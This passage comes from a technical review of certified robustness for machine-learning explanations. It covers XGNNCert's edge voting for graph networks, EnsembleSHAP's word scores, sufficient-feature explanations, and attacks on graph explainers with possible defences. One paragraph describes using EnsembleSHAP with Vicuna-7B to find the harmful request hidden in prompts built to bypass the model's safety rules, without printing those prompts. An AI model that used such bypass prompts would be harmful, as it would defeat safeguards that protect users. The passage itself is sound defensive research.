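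| La Malfa and colleagues | The class stays the same | Any replacement of words outside the explanation by near neighbours in the embedding space | Whether the explainer would select the same words again |

Only XGNNCert covers the attacks that are the main subject here, which preserve the prediction and change the explanation.

### Voting on the edges of a graph

XGNNCert divides the graph so that each edit can affect only one part, then lets the parts vote:

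1. Give every possible pair of nodes a group number from 1 to *T* (70 by default) with a hash function, which turns the two node numbers into a fixed but random-looking value.
2. For each group, build a subgraph from the graph's own edges in that group. Then choose about 30% of the other groups at random and add every possible pair of nodes in them, whether or not the graph has an edge there.
3. Classify each subgraph and take the majority label.
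4. Run an explainer such as PGExplainer on each subgraph that got the majority label. Every edge in the top 30% of a subgraph's scores receives one vote.
5. Return the *k* edges of the original graph with the most votes.

The pairs added in step 2 come from the complete graph, in which every node is connected to every other, so an attacker can't change them. Adding or deleting an edge therefore affects only the subgraph for that edge's own group. With *M* edits, at most *M* subgraphs change, and each vote count rises or falls by at most *M*. At least λ of the explanatory edges stay, ignoring ties, if

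$$n_l-n_h>2M$$

Here *n<sub>l</sub>* is the vote count of the λ-th strongest explanatory edge, and *n<sub>h</sub>* is that of the (*k* − λ + 1)-th strongest competitor. The competitors are the graph's other edges, plus the *M* missing edges with the most votes, which the attacker might add.

Suppose an explanation has three edges with 20, 17 and 12 votes. The top two of the graph's other edges have 9 and 8 votes, and the top two missing edges have 11 and 7.

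| Explanatory edges that must stay | *n<sub>l</sub>* | *n<sub>h</sub>* | Margin | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| All 3 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the edge with 17 votes still has at least 14 after three edits, while the competitor with 9 votes can reach at most 12. Only the edge that started with 11 could catch up, so the attacker can remove at most one of the three edges from the explanation. The label must also stay the same. If 55 subgraphs vote for it and 15 for another label, it survives 19 edits, so the explanation is more vulnerable than the label.

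The same rule explains why the certificate is zero without the complete graph. Each edge would then appear in only one subgraph and get at most one vote, but certifying against even one edit requires a margin of more than two votes. At the default settings, an edge appears in about 22 subgraphs, which limits the certificate to roughly ten edits. More subgraphs would raise this limit but tend to make the explanations less accurate.

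### What the graph certificate achieves

Li and colleagues tested XGNNCert on small artificial graphs with planted shapes and on two sets of molecules. The table shows results without an attack, using PGExplainer and a graph convolutional network with 70 subgraphs. Explanation accuracy here is the share of selected edges that belong to the known answer.

| Graphs | Explanation accuracy, original | With voting | Prediction accuracy, original | With voting |
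|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Diamond | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.935 |
| Wheel | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.900 |
| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| Fluoride–carbonyl | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Explanation accuracy fell slightly for the first two shapes and sharply for the molecules. Accuracy fell in every row, although the paper's abstract describes the method as not compromising predictive performance. With another type of network (GIN), accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.714 on the fluoride–carbonyl molecules.

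For the house graphs, the proof guarantees that at least two explanatory edges stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 edits. The paper's text describes this as two out of five, but its dataset table lists six edges for a house. These graphs have only about 16 edges, so two random selections of six would share 2.3 edges on average. The guarantee is stronger than chance because it holds in the worst case, but most of the explanation can still change.

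The proof compares the new explanation with the old one, so the guarantee protects wrong edges in the old explanation as well as correct ones. The paper calls the guaranteed edges correct on the assumption that the old explanation was right.

With such small graphs, the hashing also leaves most groups without any of the graph's edges, since 16 edges falling at random into 70 groups land in only about 14 of them. The other 56 subgraphs consist entirely of edges from the complete graph and would be the same for any graph with the same nodes. Many of the votes are therefore stable because they don't depend on the graph's edges, and the classifier must get much of its accuracy from other information, such as the node features.

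The proof applies to the voting classifier and the voting explainer, so someone who runs PGExplainer on an ordinary network gets no protection. The underlying explainer must also give the same scores every time for the same subgraph, or the votes could change without an edit. Li and colleagues avoided GNNExplainer because its explanations vary between runs. Renumbering the nodes changes the hash values and can change the explanation, although the results were fairly stable when Li and colleagues tried it.

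XGNNCert needs 70 explanations per graph instead of one, though it can compute them in parallel. Memory is a bigger obstacle for large graphs. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible node pairs, so 70 subgraphs that each include 30% of them would hold about 10 million edges in total.

The 2024 two-flip attack on graph explanations replaced 0 to 7% of XGNNCert's explanatory edges, compared with 48 to 84% for V-InfoR, an explainer designed to withstand corrupted graphs but without a proof that it does. The certificate is better evidence of XGNNCert's robustness than this comparison, because the attack was designed for ordinary explainers.

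### Word scores from random subsets

EnsembleSHAP explains a text classifier that already works by voting. For each prediction, the classifier takes many random subsets of *k* words out of *d*, masks the rest, labels each subset with a base model such as BERT, and returns the majority label. The score of word *i* is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{a subset gets the majority label}\mid\text{it contains word } i\big)$$

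Suppose a text has the four words "plot", "is", "painfully" and "slow", and each subset has two of them. If the base model labels a subset negative whenever it contains "painfully" or "slow", five of the six subsets are negative. Every subset with "slow" is negative, so "slow" scores 1/4, as does "painfully". Two of the three subsets with "plot" are negative, so "plot" scores 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, as does "is". The scores add up to 5/6, the share of subsets that voted for the label. Wang and Jia prove that the scores always add up to this share, and that they rank words in the same order as Shapley values for the voting classifier.

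The certificate concerns an attacker who tries to change the prediction by changing some words while keeping those words' scores low, much as GEAttack does with edges. This combination is difficult because the attacker can influence only the subsets that contain a changed word. To change the prediction, enough of those subsets must switch to the new label, which raises the changed words' scores for that label.

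For example, take a text of 50 words with 10 in each subset. Before the attack, 90% of the subsets vote for the original label and 10% for the other, so every word has a score of 0.1/50 = 0.002 for the other label. To change the majority, the attacker must switch the votes of at least 40% of the subsets, which raises the changed words' total score for that label by at least 0.4/10 = 0.04.

If the attacker changes three words, one of them can gain at most 1/50 = 0.02. The other two then gain at least 0.02 between them, so at least one of them reaches 0.012. An unchanged word gains only from subsets that also contain a changed word, and it can reach at most 0.0113. Any list of the two or more highest-scored words must therefore include at least two of the three changed words. This calculation ignores sampling error, which the real certificate accounts for with 10,000 subsets and a 99% confidence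 level.

Wang and Jia report that the guaranteed share of changed words rises with the length of the list and falls as the attacker changes more words. The explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds because it reuses the classifier's predictions. Most of the computation is in the classifier, which runs the base model 1,000 times per text by default.

Deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP scored highest changed the label for 60% of unattacked IMDb reviews, compared with 30% when Shapley values chose the words. The comparison is biased towards EnsembleSHAP because the Shapley values were computed for the base model instead of the voting classifier. Computing them for the voting classifier could take a million runs per text.

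Another experiment used EnsembleSHAP with Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to find the harmful request inside prompts designed to bypass the model's safety rules. Depending on the type of prompt, 38 to 66% of the ten highest-scored words belonged to the request, compared with 33 to 65% for LIME. The certificate tests covered only text classification.

The same counting argument gives a weak guarantee against edits that preserve the prediction. In the 50-word text, changing one word affects at most 9/49, or 18%, of the subsets that contain any given other word. Two unchanged words therefore can't swap ranks if their scores differ by more than 37% of the maximum score.

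### Features that are enough for the prediction

La Malfa and colleagues return a set of words instead of scores. A set *E* counts as a robust explanation if the prediction stays the same however the other words move within their allowed regions:

$$\forall x'\in B_E(x):\; M(x')=M(x)$$

*M* is the classifier, *x* is the text's embedding, and *B<sub>E</sub>*(*x*) contains every version that leaves the words in *E* unchanged. Every other word's embedding can move anywhere in a box that encloses its nearest neighbours, typically 15 or 25 of them. The guarantee therefore covers every combination of those neighbours, as well as points that match no real word. The researchers trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, so a word's neighbours tend to share its sentiment but may not be synonyms.

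A program searches for the smallest such set by proposing candidates and passing each to a verification tool, which either proves the condition or returns a version of the text that breaks it. The search can take exponential time in the worst case. The experiments tested simple fully connected and convolutional networks on 40 texts of up to 100 words.

If the allowed regions are too large, the only robust explanation may be the whole text. This happened for one ten-word review with a different type of region, a ball of radius 0.1 around each word.

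The same test can check other explainers. Anchors selects words that should almost always be enough for the prediction. On film reviews, its explanations of fully connected networks had an average estimated precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% of them passed the test, and none of its explanations of convolutional networks did. Anchors doesn't guarantee this kind of robustness, but the method behind the test can add the fewest words needed to make an Anchors explanation pass.

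*FAME* (2026) uses approximate bounds on a neural network's output to give the same kind of guarantee. If the bounds prove that a set is enough, the result also holds for the real network, but the set may be larger than necessary.

This approach also suits tables. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes how to write a model as logical constraints and find a smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction, whatever values the others take. In the loan example with two thresholds, income alone is enough to approve the applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 9. Raising savings to 10 halves income's Shapley value, but income alone is still enough, so the old explanation remains true. Savings alone is now enough too, so a program could return either feature as the explanation.

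None of these methods certifies that a table's SHAP or LIME scores stay the same when a category changes. Li and colleagues mention a voting certificate for predictions on tables, but it doesn't cover explanations. For tree models, the exhaustive search suggested earlier would certify the scores for one record. For smooth models, Lin and colleagues' limit on changes in Shapley values already gives a guarantee, though often a loose one.

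### Detecting attacks and hiding the explainer

In their 2024 attack study, Li and colleagues tried to detect altered graphs with two measures of structural similarity, NetSim and DeltaCon. Every graph altered by the deduction-based attack had a similarity above 0.95 to its original, as expected from an attack that changes few edges and has to pass a strict test on node degrees. Detection would usually be harder for a defender, who would have no original graph for comparison.

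Another possible defence is to hide the explainer's loss, and the substitute-loss attack by Li and colleagues tests this. For molecules, the table shows the share of explanatory edges that dropped out after two flips.

| Explainer | Random flips | Loss hidden | Loss known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 42.5% | 64.8% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% |

Hiding the explainer's loss function removed about three quarters of the attack's advantage over random flips for GNNExplainer and about half for GSAT. This helps, but the loss is hard to keep secret because many services use explainers whose loss functions are public. Limiting queries to the explainer would probably add little protection, since with two flips the attack needs to compare only three combinations of added and deleted edges. Hiding the classifier's gradients might help more, because the attack uses them to find candidate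 flips.
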